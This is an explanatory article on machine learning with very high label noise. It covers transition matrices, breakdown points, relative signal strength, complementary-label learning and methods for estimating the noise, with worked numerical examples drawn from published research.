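# Learning with very high label noise, and the role of calibration and prior knowledge

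## Label noise, noise ratios and the kinds of error

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine-learning system's training data. It matters most in classification, where a program called a classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a news article, to one class from a fixed list. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs agree with a set of labelled examples. If some labels are wrong, the algorithm adjusts the classifier to agree with those too. Yet classifiers sometimes learn the right answers even when half or more of the labels are wrong. Whether they do depends on how many labels are wrong, which wrong classes those labels name, and prior knowledge about the right answers.

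### True label, noisy label, noisy prediction

Suppose a publisher sorts articles into four topics: politics, business, science and technology. One article describes a new camera on a telescope. Its correct topic, science, is the true label, y. A hurried worker filed it under technology, and that topic, recorded in the training data, is the noisy label, ỹ. Every recorded label is called noisy, including the correct ones, because the record alone does not show which are correct. After training on thousands of such records, the classifier receives the article and outputs a topic, the noisy prediction, ŷ. The output may be science, if the classifier learned the general pattern of articles about telescopes, or technology, if it learned to reproduce the worker's mistake.

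*From Noisy Prediction to True Label* (Bae, Shin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the true label, the noisy label ỹ and the classifier's prediction ŷ because a trained classifier's predictions may contain fewer errors than the labels it learned from. A correction can therefore start from ŷ instead of ỹ.

### Where wrong labels come from

Expert labelling is expensive, and most cheaper substitutes produce errors. The best-known substitute is crowd work. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a base rate of three cents to label ten tiny photographs. Labels taken from web pages are cheaper still. Clothing1M, a collection of a million product photographs from shopping sites, takes its labels from the text around each picture, and WebVision contains 2.4 million images collected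 from the web using a list of 1,000 concepts.

Rules can also label text. For example, a rule might mark every question that begins with "who" as a question about a person. *DYGEN* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used such rules to label three of its datasets. Language models are a more recent source of labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the common practice of using one model to judge whether another model's answer fits the supplied text, then training a detector on those judgements. A rule or model tends to repeat the same mistake on similar inputs, whereas a tired worker's mistakes are more scattered. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes crowdsourcing, rules and automated labelling as potentially both noisy and systematically biased.

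The usual definitions don't cover some errors. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) distinguishes closed-set noise, where the true class is on the list, from open-set noise, where it is missing. A recipe filed under any of the publisher's four topics would be open-set noise. Some inputs also have more than one correct class, as Wei and colleagues found among the photographs they had labelled. The definitions below assume that each input has exactly one true class and that this class is on the list.

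### The noise ratio and the transition matrix

The noise ratio, ε, is the share of training labels that differ from the true label. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), cites reported ratios of 8 to 38.5 percent for real datasets. To study higher ratios, researchers usually corrupt the labels of a clean dataset on purpose and keep the originals for scoring.

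A single ratio leaves out where the errors go. The transition matrix, T, supplies this. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j:

Tᵢⱼ = P(ỹ = j | y = i)

Each row of the matrix T adds up to 1, and the diagonal entry Tᵢᵢ is the share of class i with correct labels. The noise ratio is ε = Σᵢ P(y = i) × (1 − Tᵢᵢ), where P(y = i) is the share of examples whose true class is i.

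Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly. With K classes, every diagonal entry is 1 − ε and every other entry is ε/(K − 1). For the publisher's four topics at 50 percent noise, the matrix is:

| True label | Politics | Business | Science | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Business | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Science | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
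| Technology | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

(The off-diagonal entries are one sixth, rounded.)

Asymmetric noise favours particular mistakes. Song and colleagues require only that some wrong class be likelier than another, and they reserve the name pair noise for the strict case in which all the errors of a class go to one other class. If politics and business change places, and science and technology do the same, the matrix at 50 percent is:

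| True label | Politics | Business | Science | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Business | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Science | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Technology | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Half the labels are wrong in both datasets, but the one with pair noise is much harder to learn from. Under symmetric noise, science articles are labeled "science" three times as often as any other topic. Under pair noise, science and technology articles have the same distribution of labels, so no number of labels can separate the two topics. The breakdown point for pair noise is therefore 50 percent, the ratio at which the true class stops being the most frequent label for its examples. For this reason, *DivideMix* (2020), a widely used training method, was tested on asymmetric noise at 40 percent.

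### One percentage, several meanings

A published noise ratio can overstate the share of wrong labels, depending on how the symmetric noise was produced. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) compares two methods, both of which relabel a fraction r of the examples. The first draws each new label from the other classes, so r is the true noise ratio. The second draws from all K classes, including the correct one, so some new labels are correct by chance and the true noise ratio is only r × (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, "80 percent noise" produced by the second method means that 72 percent of the labels are wrong.

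| Stated rate, with redrawing | Wrong labels, 4 classes | Wrong labels, 10 classes | Wrong labels, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 80% | 60% | 72% | 79.2% |
| 90% | 67.5% | 81% | 89.1% |

The main experiments in *DivideMix* redraw labels from all classes, including the true one, and an appendix gives results with the true label excluded. *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting* (2019) excludes the true label and for that reason does not compare its results with those from redrawn labels.

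At extreme noise rates, the true class can be the most or the least common label, depending on whether noisy labels are redrawn from all classes or only from the wrong ones. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests its method at 98 percent noise on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The paper describes flips to "any other class", but its formula for the share of correct labels implies redrawing from all ten. With redrawing from all ten, 11.8 percent of the labels are correct and each wrong class gets 9.8 percent, so the true class is still slightly more common than any other. If labels flip only to other classes, 2 percent are correct and each wrong class gets 10.9 percent, so the true class is the least common. The reported accuracy of 56.5 percent fits redrawing from all ten classes much better.

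The percentage quoted for asymmetric noise can be higher than the share of all labels that are wrong. In the usual setup for CIFAR-10, some trucks are relabeled as automobiles, some birds as airplanes, some deer as horses, some cats as dogs and some dogs as cats. *AugLoss* (2022) states that the other five classes keep their labels. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) uses a flip probability of 40 percent in the affected classes, so only 20 percent of all labels are wrong.

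CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes in twenty groups of five, and papers differ in how they flip labels within those groups. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) flips labels from every class to the next class in its group, so a stated rate of 40 percent means that 40 percent of all labels are wrong. *Derivative Manipulation* swaps labels between only two classes in each group, so the same stated rate makes 16 percent of all labels wrong.

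### Noise that depends on the example

With a single transition matrix, every science article has the same probability of being mislabeled "technology". In practice, the article on the telescope camera is much more likely to get that label than one on whale migration. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) gives blurred images as another example of inputs that are easy to mislabel, and adds that errors also depend on the rater, since more expert raters make fewer mistakes. Noise is instance-dependent when its probability and direction vary with the individual example, so each input x has its own transition matrix, T(x).

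Most experiments generate it with a procedure from Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, or a close variant. It works as follows:

1. For each example, draw a flip rate q from a normal distribution whose mean is the desired noise ratio and whose standard deviation is 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1.
2. For each true class, draw a table of random weights, once for the whole dataset.
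3. Multiply the example's features (the numbers that describe it, such as pixel values) by the table for its true class. This yields one score per class.
4. Set the score of the true class to minus infinity, which rules it out as a wrong label.
5. Turn the other scores into probabilities that add up to q, with higher scores getting larger shares. The true label keeps probability 1 − q.
6. Draw the noisy label from these probabilities.

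Suppose the telescope article has a flip rate of 0.6 and scores of 0 for politics, 1 for business and 3 for technology. Step 5 converts these scores with the softmax function, which makes each label's share of the flip rate proportional to e raised to its score. The probabilities are then about 0.03 for politics, 0.07 for business, 0.51 for technology and 0.40 for science, so the article is more likely to be wrongly labelled technology than correctly labelled science.

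Such cases occur even at moderate settings, because at an average noise ratio of 40 percent, about one example in six draws a flip rate above 50 percent. Above an average of 50 percent they become hard to avoid, and *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) prevents them by capping the probability of each wrong label at 0.9 times that of the true one. In the example, the cap would lower technology to 0.36 and move the surplus to politics and business. So two datasets with "60 percent instance-dependent noise" can differ in whether the true class is always the likeliest label.

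The procedure is also less realistic than its name suggests. The flip rate comes from a random draw that ignores the features, so a blurred photograph is no more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one. The features affect only which wrong label an example gets, and because the weights are random, that label is unrelated to the classes people confuse. Bae and colleagues add a harsher variant that targets difficult examples. They train a classifier, rank the examples by the probability it gives to the true class, and, starting from the lowest, relabel each with the most probable wrong class until they reach the desired noise ratio.

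All of these recipes are simplifications. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), researchers rely on random or class-based flips because they poorly understand how real annotation errors arise.

### Embeddings and neighbours

Several methods for coping with wrong labels look for evidence in the inputs, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from an input. One can think of it as the input's position in a space. Inputs with similar content are usually close together, so articles about telescopes form a cluster whatever topics the workers recorded for them.

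A k-nearest-neighbour vote guesses an example's true label by taking the most common noisy label among the k examples closest to it. Suppose the telescope article has twelve neighbours, all of them truly science. Under 50 percent symmetric noise, about six are labelled "science" and about two carry each of the other labels, so science wins easily. Under 50 percent pair noise, the expected count is six for science and six for technology, so the vote is equally likely to pick either.

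The vote also depends on good positions in feature space. Li and colleagues take the positions from a network trained on images without labels, so wrong labels cannot distort them, as they could if the network were trained on the noisy labels.

### Prior and posterior

A neighbour vote is one way to form a prior, which is a belief about an example's true label before its own noisy label or noisy prediction comes into account. The posterior is the belief after combining the two. When a single transition matrix describes the noise, Bayes' rule gives the combination. For each class i, multiply the prior by the probability that the class would produce the observed label j, then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

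P(y = i | ỹ = j, x) ∝ P(y = i | x) × Tᵢⱼ

For the telescope article, let the prior be 60 percent science, 30 percent technology and 5 percent each for politics and business. The recorded label is "technology". The two matrices above lead to different conclusions:

| Topic | Prior | Posterior, symmetric noise | Posterior, pair noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Business | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |
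| Science | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Technology | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Under symmetric noise, a technology article is three times as likely as a science article to carry this label, which outweighs the two-to-one prior odds in favor of science. Under pair noise, both topics produce the label equally often, so the odds remain two to one for science, and the label only rules out politics and business. As labels get worse, the answer depends more on the prior, so a bad prior does more harm.

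### Confidence calibration

Classifiers normally output a probability for every class, and the highest of these is the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Confidence calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the classifier is right. For example, of the articles it sorts by topic with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be in the correct topic. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the gap between confidence and accuracy as one number. A classifier can be well calibrated but inaccurate. One that is right half the time and always has 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated.

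Bae and colleagues use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean correcting wrong predictions. Their "noisy prediction calibration" (NPC) maps a trained classifier's predictions to probable true labels. This does not by itself make the probabilities attached to those labels trustworthy.

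## How much a noisy label tells, and where learning fails

In the telescope article example, the label "technology" outweighed a prior that favored science, even with 50 percent symmetric noise. Whether a label can do this depends on the noise ratio and the number of classes.

### The weight of one label

Suppose an example carries the label B. Under symmetric noise, this happens with probability 1 − ε if its true class is B and with probability ε/(K − 1) if its true class is any other. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the factor

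(1 − ε)(K − 1)/ε

By Bayes' rule, observing the label multiplies the odds of B by this factor. The odds of B are its probability divided by the total probability of all other classes, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The odds of B against any single rival class grow by the same factor.

| Noise ratio | 2 classes | 4 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12 | 36 | 396 |
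| 50% | 1 | 3 | 9 | 99 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 24.75 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 11 |

With two classes, a label that is wrong half the time gives no information about the true class. With 100 classes and errors spread evenly among them, the same label multiplies the odds of the class it names by 99, because any particular wrong label is rare. A factor below 1 means the label is evidence against the class it names.

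The same factor appears in research on combining the answers of several crowd workers. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, describe a worker who is right with a fixed probability and whose errors fall evenly on the other classes. This is symmetric noise. In *Cheaper and Better* (2015), the weight that Bayes' rule assigns to such a worker's vote is the logarithm of the factor above. Adding the weights of several votes multiplies their factors, which is valid only if the workers make their mistakes independently. With ten classes and 80 percent noise, three such workers who all choose B multiply its odds by 2.25³, or about 11, slightly more than one worker does at 50 percent noise.

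Most training sets have one label per example, however, and then the prior matters a great deal. Take ten classes and a prior that gives class A a probability of 0.5 and each of the other nine 0.5/9, or about 0.056. The prior odds of A against B are nine to one. Now the recorded label is B:

| Noise ratio | Factor | Posterior of A | Posterior of B | Other eight classes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
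| 20% | 36 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

At 20 percent noise, the label easily outweighs the prior. At 50 percent, the label changes the odds by a factor of nine, which exactly cancels the prior odds. At 80 percent, the prior outweighs the label.

If the prior was right, a wrong label therefore does little damage. But if the true class is B, the prior was badly wrong, and heavy noise prevents the correction because fewer of these examples are labeled B and each B label moves the odds less. Averaged over all the labels an example of class B can receive, the probability of B rises from a prior of 0.056 to 0.55 at 20 percent noise, 0.19 at 50 percent and only 0.06 at 80 percent.

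Bayes' rule also carries any error in the prior odds through to the posterior odds in full. If someone overstates the prior odds of A against B by a factor of three, the posterior odds are also three times too high, whatever the noise ratio. This error is usually harmless when the evidence multiplies the odds by 36, but it can decide the answer when the evidence multiplies them by only 2.25.

### The breakdown point

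A classifier has more to go on than one label, since it learns from many similar examples at once. Weak evidence adds up, provided that it points the right way on average. Under symmetric noise, the true class stays the most frequent label as long as

1 − ε > ε/(K − 1), which means ε < (K − 1)/K

This is the breakdown point for symmetric noise, where the factor for a single label also falls to 1. It is 50 percent for two classes, 75 percent for four, 90 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred.

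*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) calls this the tipping point and extends it to errors spread evenly over only s of the wrong classes. The true class is then the most likely label as long as 1 − ε > ε/s, so the breakdown point is s/(s + 1). For pair noise (s = 1) it is 50 percent, as before, regardless of the number of classes. It rises to 67 percent when errors are spread over two wrong classes and 83 percent when they are spread over five.

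An error rate of 50 percent is therefore a limit only for some kinds of noise. Suppose 60 percent of science articles have wrong labels. If the errors are spread evenly over the other three topics, 40 percent of the articles are labeled "science" and 20 percent are labeled with each wrong topic, so a classifier can still learn the right answer. If 45 percent are instead labeled "technology", the classifier learns to label science articles as technology.

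Learning can also fail when the overall noise ratio is far below 50 percent, because the correct label has to be the most frequent one within each class and each kind of input. If science makes up a tenth of the publisher's articles, and workers file 60 percent of the science articles under technology but make no other mistakes, only 6 percent of all labels are wrong. Yet a classifier that predicts the most frequent label for each kind of article will label every science article as technology.

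Oyen and colleagues tested this kind of concentration by training a small neural network on artificial data, points in a plane belonging to up to ten classes. Under symmetric noise, the network stayed accurate until the noise was close to the predicted breakdown point. They then made errors most likely for points far from any class boundary, where the true class is clearest, and each error changed the label to the most plausible wrong class. This noise lowered accuracy markedly at overall ratios of only 10 and 20 percent, because it created regions where most labels were wrong.

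### Relative signal strength

The breakdown point separates inputs that a classifier can learn from those it cannot, but it leaves out how hard the learnable ones are. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure this with the relative signal strength. For an input x, let ηᵢ be the probability that its true label is class i, and let η̃ᵢ be the probability that its noisy label is class i. The relative signal strength is

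M(x) = minⱼ (maxᵢ η̃ᵢ − η̃ⱼ) / (maxᵢ ηᵢ − ηⱼ)

For each class j, the numerator is the lead that the most likely noisy label has over j, and the denominator is the lead that the most likely true label has over j. The ratio is the share of the true lead that survives the noise. The minimum picks the class for which the least survives. (Where both leads are zero, the definition sets the ratio to infinity, so that class drops out.)

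Suppose an article is certainly about science, but such articles are labeled "science" with probability 0.6, "technology" with probability 0.3 and "politics" with probability 0.1. The true lead of science over each other class is 1. In the noisy labels, its lead is 0.3 over technology and 0.5 over politics, so the relative signal strength is 0.3. If "technology" were the most frequent label, the strength would be 0, because the numerator would be technology's noisy lead over itself, which is 0, and the denominator would be its true deficit to science, which is positive.

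Zhu and colleagues use this measure to bound the excess risk, which is how much more often a trained classifier errs than the best possible one. Let λ be the share of inputs whose signal strength is κ or less, and let n be the number of training examples. For any learning method that uses only the noisy data, there is some problem of this kind on which the expected excess risk is at least

λ(K − 1)/K + c/(κ√n)

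where c is a positive constant. The authors also prove an upper bound for the simplest method available, which treats the noisy labels as correct and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest of them. Its excess risk is at most λ plus a term that shrinks like √V/(κ√n), leaving out logarithmic factors. V measures how flexible the set of candidate classifiers is, and the set has to include the one that always predicts the most likely noisy label.

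The two bounds are close. With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the worst-case loss of accuracy is at least 9 percentage points however much data there is, and a learner that ignores the noise loses at most 10 points once it has enough data. A refinement in the same paper shows that enough data makes up for a weak signal, as long as its strength is above zero, so the permanent loss comes only from inputs for which the most likely noisy label is wrong.

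The share of inputs with no signal can be small even when the noise ratio is high. In a set of CIFAR-10 photographs labeled by crowd workers, 40 percent of the labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimated that at most 4 percent of the inputs have no signal. Their estimate uses two classifiers, one trained on the true labels and one on the workers' labels, in place of the unknown probabilities.

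#### When the most likely label is still right

Two theorems in the paper state when every input keeps its signal. The first covers problems in which every input has one certain true class. In these problems, the most likely noisy label is correct for every input if and only if every transition matrix T(x) is diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is the largest in its row. This can hold even when the noise differs from input to input and more than half the labels are wrong.

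If some inputs are ambiguous, diagonal dominance doesn't guarantee that the most likely class is also the most frequent label. Suppose that articles of a certain kind are truly science 55 percent of the time and technology 45 percent. Workers label 60 percent of the science articles and 90 percent of the technology articles correctly, and confuse only these two topics. The matrix is diagonally dominant, but the label "science" appears with probability 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.375, so "technology" is the more frequent label. The second theorem shows that only symmetric noise below the breakdown point keeps the most likely class the most frequent label for every possible problem. The noise ratio may still vary between inputs, as long as the errors at each input are spread evenly over the wrong classes.

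#### The price in data

For symmetric noise the relative signal strength has a simple form. The noise shrinks every lead by the same proportion, so the strength is

κ = 1 − εK/(K − 1)

The bounds depend on the number of examples, n, only through the term κ√n. To keep that term unchanged when κ falls, n has to grow in proportion to 1/κ². With ten classes, this means about 5 times as much data as with clean labels at 50 percent noise, and 81 times as much at 80 percent. The table lists these figures alongside accuracies from an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, averaged over five runs. They flipped labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, always to a wrong class, then trained a small neural network without any protection against noise.

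| Noise ratio, 10 classes | Signal strength | Data needed relative to clean labels | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 | 1.7 times | 98.7% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 5 times | 98.0% |
| 80% | 0.11 | 81 times | 91.3% |
| 85% | 0.06 | 324 times | 84.9% |
| 90% | 0 | no amount suffices | 9.1% |
| 95% | 0 | no amount suffices | 0.1% |

The multiples come from a worst-case bound and are not forecasts. MNIST has tens of thousands of digits that are easy to tell apart, so the network lost less than eight points of accuracy at 80 percent noise with no extra data. But accuracy does collapse between 85 and 90 percent noise, as the theory predicts. At 95 percent, the network is wrong almost every time, far worse than guessing, because the true class is the least frequent label.

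With two classes, accuracy drops sharply at 50 percent label noise. Zhu and colleagues drew 200 points from each of two overlapping clusters and trained a simple linear classifier. Average accuracy was 92 percent with clean labels, 89 percent at 40 percent noise and 20 percent at 55 percent. At exactly 50 percent the labels contain no information, so the average of 65 percent there, from runs ranging from 50 to 80 percent, was due to chance.

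### Whether to ignore the noise

If simply ignoring the noise is nearly optimal, the many specialised methods for noisy labels would seem to be wasted effort. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, come to a similar conclusion for two classes. In their setting, the probabilities of mislabelling a positive and a negative example can both vary with the input, and their sum is at most ρ. They prove that, for any method trained only on noisy data, there is a problem on which its expected excess risk is at least ρ/16, however many examples it has. Ignoring the noise gives an excess risk of at most 3ρ plus a term that vanishes with more data.

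Both limits are proportional to ρ, and in that sense they match, but they are not very informative when noise is heavy. At ρ = 0.8, the lower limit is 5 percentage points and the upper limit is 240, which is no constraint because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The useful part of the paper is the construction behind the lower limit, because it shows exactly what cannot be learned from noisy labels.

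Im and Grigas imagine two worlds with the same three inputs, a, b and c. Input a is always positive and c is always negative in both worlds, and only b differs. With ρ = 0.8, the construction works out as follows:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Share of b that is truly positive | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Errors at b | 40% of positives get a negative label | 40% of negatives get a positive label |
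| Share of b labelled positive | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The right answer for b is "positive" in the first world and "negative" in the second, but the noisy data look identical, so no method can do better than guessing, even though only a third of the labels at b are wrong. The certain examples at a and c don't help, because the error rates at b can't be inferred from those at a and c.

A little outside information is enough to identify the right world. The majority among eleven true labels for b would do so more than 99 percent of the time. A prior could do so without any true labels, for example if b closely resembles inputs of known class. Zhu and colleagues likewise limit their lower bound to classifiers trained only on noisy data "without additional assumptions". Ignoring the noise is thus nearly optimal for someone with no other information, but people usually have some, which is why priors matter.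 A wrong prior, however, would pick the wrong world, and no number of noisy labels at b would reveal the mistake.

In practice, the upper bound is also informative only when the candidate classifiers have limited flexibility relative to the amount of data, but large neural networks are flexible enough to fit individual wrong labels (memorisation). Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that specialised methods often beat a large network trained directly on noisy labels. They recommend training only a simple linear classifier, on features from a network trained without the noisy labels.

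Even that classifier's accuracy depends on the type of noise. On CIFAR-10, it reached 99 percent accuracy with 50 percent symmetric noise, but 75 percent with 50 percent instance-dependent noise generated by the procedure of Xia and colleagues. This is probably because the procedure tends to give similar photographs the same wrong label, which brings many of them close to the 50 percent noise rate at which learning breaks down when errors go to a single class.

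### Learning beyond the breakdown point

The most useful thing to know about noisy labels is how the errors arose. Suppose there are only two topics, science and technology, and 80 percent of the labels are wrong. A classifier trained on them will be wrong about nearly everything. Someone who knows the 80 percent figure can swap all the labels, leaving only 20 percent wrong.

The transition matrix extends this trick to any number of classes. The probability of each noisy label is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the true classes:

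P(ỹ = j | x) = Σᵢ P(y = i | x) × Tᵢⱼ

If T is known, these are K equations in K unknowns. A classifier trained on many noisy examples can estimate the left-hand side, and solving the equations gives the true probabilities. For the two topics, let p be the probability that an article is truly science. The label "science" appears with probability 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If it appears on 26 percent of similar articles, p is 0.9.

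The method fails only if the equations have no unique solution. At 50 percent noise, the label "science" appears with probability 0.5 whatever p is, so no method can recover p from the labels. A learner who trusts the labels fails at the breakdown point and beyond it, but with symmetric noise, a learner who knows T fails only exactly at that point, because the labels become informative again at higher noise rates.

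An extreme case is the complementary label, which names a class that the example does not belong to. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, train classifiers on such labels alone, so the noise ratio is 100 percent. They know T because the system picks a class at random and asks a worker whether the example belongs to it, and each "no" yields a complementary label. The diagonal of T is therefore 0 and every other entry is 1/(K − 1).

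Training normally minimises a loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the recorded class a low probability. Let ℓ(k) be the loss if k were the true class. Ishida and colleagues replace it, for an example with complementary label k, by

−(K − 1) ℓ(k) + Σⱼ ℓ(j)

Suppose the classifier's losses for a science article are 3 for politics, 3 for business, 0.2 for science and 2 for technology, for a total of 8.2. The complementary label "politics" gives −9 + 8.2 = −0.8, "business" gives the same, and "technology" gives −6 + 8.2 = 2.2. Their average is 0.2, the loss for the true label, "science", although that label never appeared. The same calculation works for any losses, so on average the classifier trains as if it had the true labels.

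Individual losses vary considerably around the averages and can be negative. A flexible network can drive the total below zero by fitting the particular labels it happened to get. In one MNIST experiment, test accuracy peaked around when the total turned negative and then declined, so the authors added a correction that counteracts negative values.

Complementary labels, which give a class the example does not belong to, are also weak evidence. With ten classes, each wrong class appears as the complementary label with probability 1/9 and the true class never does, a gap of 0.11. With 80 percent symmetric noise, an ordinary label is the true class with probability 0.20 and each wrong class with probability 0.09, which is also a gap of 0.11. By this measure, the two kinds of label are about equally informative.

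### Estimating the transition matrix

Outside such designed schemes, T is usually unknown, and noisy data alone don't determine it. In the two-topic example, an 80 percent noise ratio with a probability p of science produces the same labels as a 20 percent noise ratio with a probability 1 − p. More generally, Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) point out in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* that one can always explain the data by assuming that there is no noise and that the true classes are as uncertain as the labels. Every method for estimating T therefore needs an assumption that rules out such explanations.

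The usual assumption is that each class has an anchor point, an input that certainly belongs to that class. The noisy labels of such inputs follow the class's row of the transition matrix T. For example, if articles that are certainly about science are labeled "science" 60 percent of the time and "technology" 40 percent, those are the entries in the science row. To find anchor points without true labels, the standard method trains a classifier on the noisy data and, for each class, picks the input with the highest predicted probability of that label.

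The estimated matrix then depends on a few predicted probabilities, which neural networks tend to exaggerate. If the network outputs 0.99 for the label "science" where the real frequency is 0.6, the matrix shows 1 percent noise for science instead of 40 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on noisy labels are considerably more overconfident than those trained on clean ones.

They address this by estimating T and the classifier together. Noise pulls the label probabilities of different inputs closer together, so among the explanations that fit the data, they favor the one in which the classifier's predictions for different inputs are furthest apart. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points*, use a geometric version of this idea. They look for the smallest shape, with the rows of T as its corners, that contains the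 noisy label probabilities of every input. They prove that this recovers T even without anchor points if the true class probabilities are scattered enough, which roughly means that the data include enough fairly clear cases of each class. If even the clearest articles are ambiguous, such methods can count real ambiguity as label noise.

Both papers also assume that T is diagonally dominant. This rules out the swapped explanation, but it excludes every case beyond the breakdown point. Knowledge of T would help most in those cases, and these methods cannot supply it.

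#### A guarantee for finite data

Until recently, the theory for such estimators covered only the limit of unlimited data. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, give what they describe as the first error bounds for a finite number of examples. Instead of relying on single anchor points, their method collects a group of clear cases for each class:

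1. For class j, train a selector that accepts some inputs and rejects the rest. It should accept inputs labelled j and as few others as possible, but it must accept at least a minimum share of all inputs.
2. Among the accepted inputs, count how often each label occurs. These frequencies are the estimated row of T for class j.

The error in any entry of that row is, with high probability, at most C × (R + S) plus a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of accepted inputs. R is the smallest share of other classes that any selector could achieve, and S is the amount by which the trained selector falls short of the best one on the noisy labels. The multiplier is

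C = 2 / (Tⱼⱼ − maxᵢ Tᵢⱼ), with the maximum over all classes i other than j

For symmetric noise, the denominator equals the relative signal strength. With ten classes, C is 2.6 at 20 percent noise, 4.5 at 50 percent and 18 at 80 percent, and it grows without limit as the noise approaches 90 percent. Even with the best possible selector and an R of only 1 percent, the bound would allow an error of 0.18 at 80 percent noise, which is larger than the 0.11 difference between a diagonal and an off-diagonal entry. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee a usable matrix at this noise ratio.

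The new method's error falls faster with more data than that of anchor-point estimates. For inputs described by ten numbers, and under a common assumption about how smoothly label probabilities vary, halving the error of an anchor-point estimate can take about 4,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much to halve the new method's sampling error. In experiments on MNIST and on a dataset of letters, the new method's error kept falling with more examples, while the anchor-point method's error levelled off. According to the paper, the new method needs separate training for every class and may struggle with rare ones.

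Their assumption requires each diagonal entry of T to be the largest in its column, whereas the usual one requires it to be the largest in its row. The label "science" must then be more likely for science articles than for articles on any other topic, even if most science articles carry another label. Suppose 60 percent of science articles are labeled "technology" and the other 40 percent "science", while 10 percent of technology articles are labeled "science". Science is past its breakdown point, but the assumption still holds, with 0.4 against 0.1 for the label "science". With an estimate of T, one could then infer that an article labeled "science" 40 percent of the time is certainly about science. For symmetric noise, the row and column conditions fail at the same point, so the column condition offers no such gain.

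#### Other sources of information about the errors

Some methods use another model's predictions in place of the missing true labels. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes a method that selects examples that appear to be correctly labelled, trains a model on them, and compares the model's predictions with the noisy labels to estimate the matrix T. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the selection. If the selected examples include systematic labelling mistakes, the model learns those mistakes and T understates the noise.

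Several labels for the same example provide firmer evidence. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that three labels with independent errors are enough to identify T, even when every input has its own matrix, and that two are not. For example, the two-class case has three unknowns, which are how common the positive class is and the error rate for each class. Two labels from the same error process provide only two independent numbers, how often a label is positive and how often both are. A third label provides the third number, how often all three are positive.

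The three labels can be for different categories when an example can belong to several categories at once. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that, in this setting, noisy labels for two other categories can replace the extra labels for the first. This works only if those two labels are independent of each other given the true label for the first category.

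Even with three independent labels, T can be identified only up to a renaming of the classes, so labels that are 20 percent wrong produce the same counts as labels that are 80 percent wrong. Telling the two cases apart requires information from another source.

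## What neural networks learn from heavily corrupted labels

With ten classes and 80 percent symmetric noise, the true class is still the most frequent label, so a learner with enough data could be right almost every time. Ordinary neural networks do much worse. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 80 percent symmetric noise. At the best point in training, it classified only 37 percent of test photographs correctly.

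The breakdown point applies to a learner that knows how often each label occurs for each kind of input. CIFAR-10 has only one label per photograph, and a network trained from scratch has to use those same labels to learn which photographs are of the same kind. A large network can also fit the labels by memorising each one, without finding any pattern.

### Two ways to fit the same labels

At 80 percent symmetric noise, a network that always outputs the most likely noisy label would be right every time. But a network that memorised its training set and gave each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph would be right only 20 percent of the time, because four out of five of those labels are wrong.

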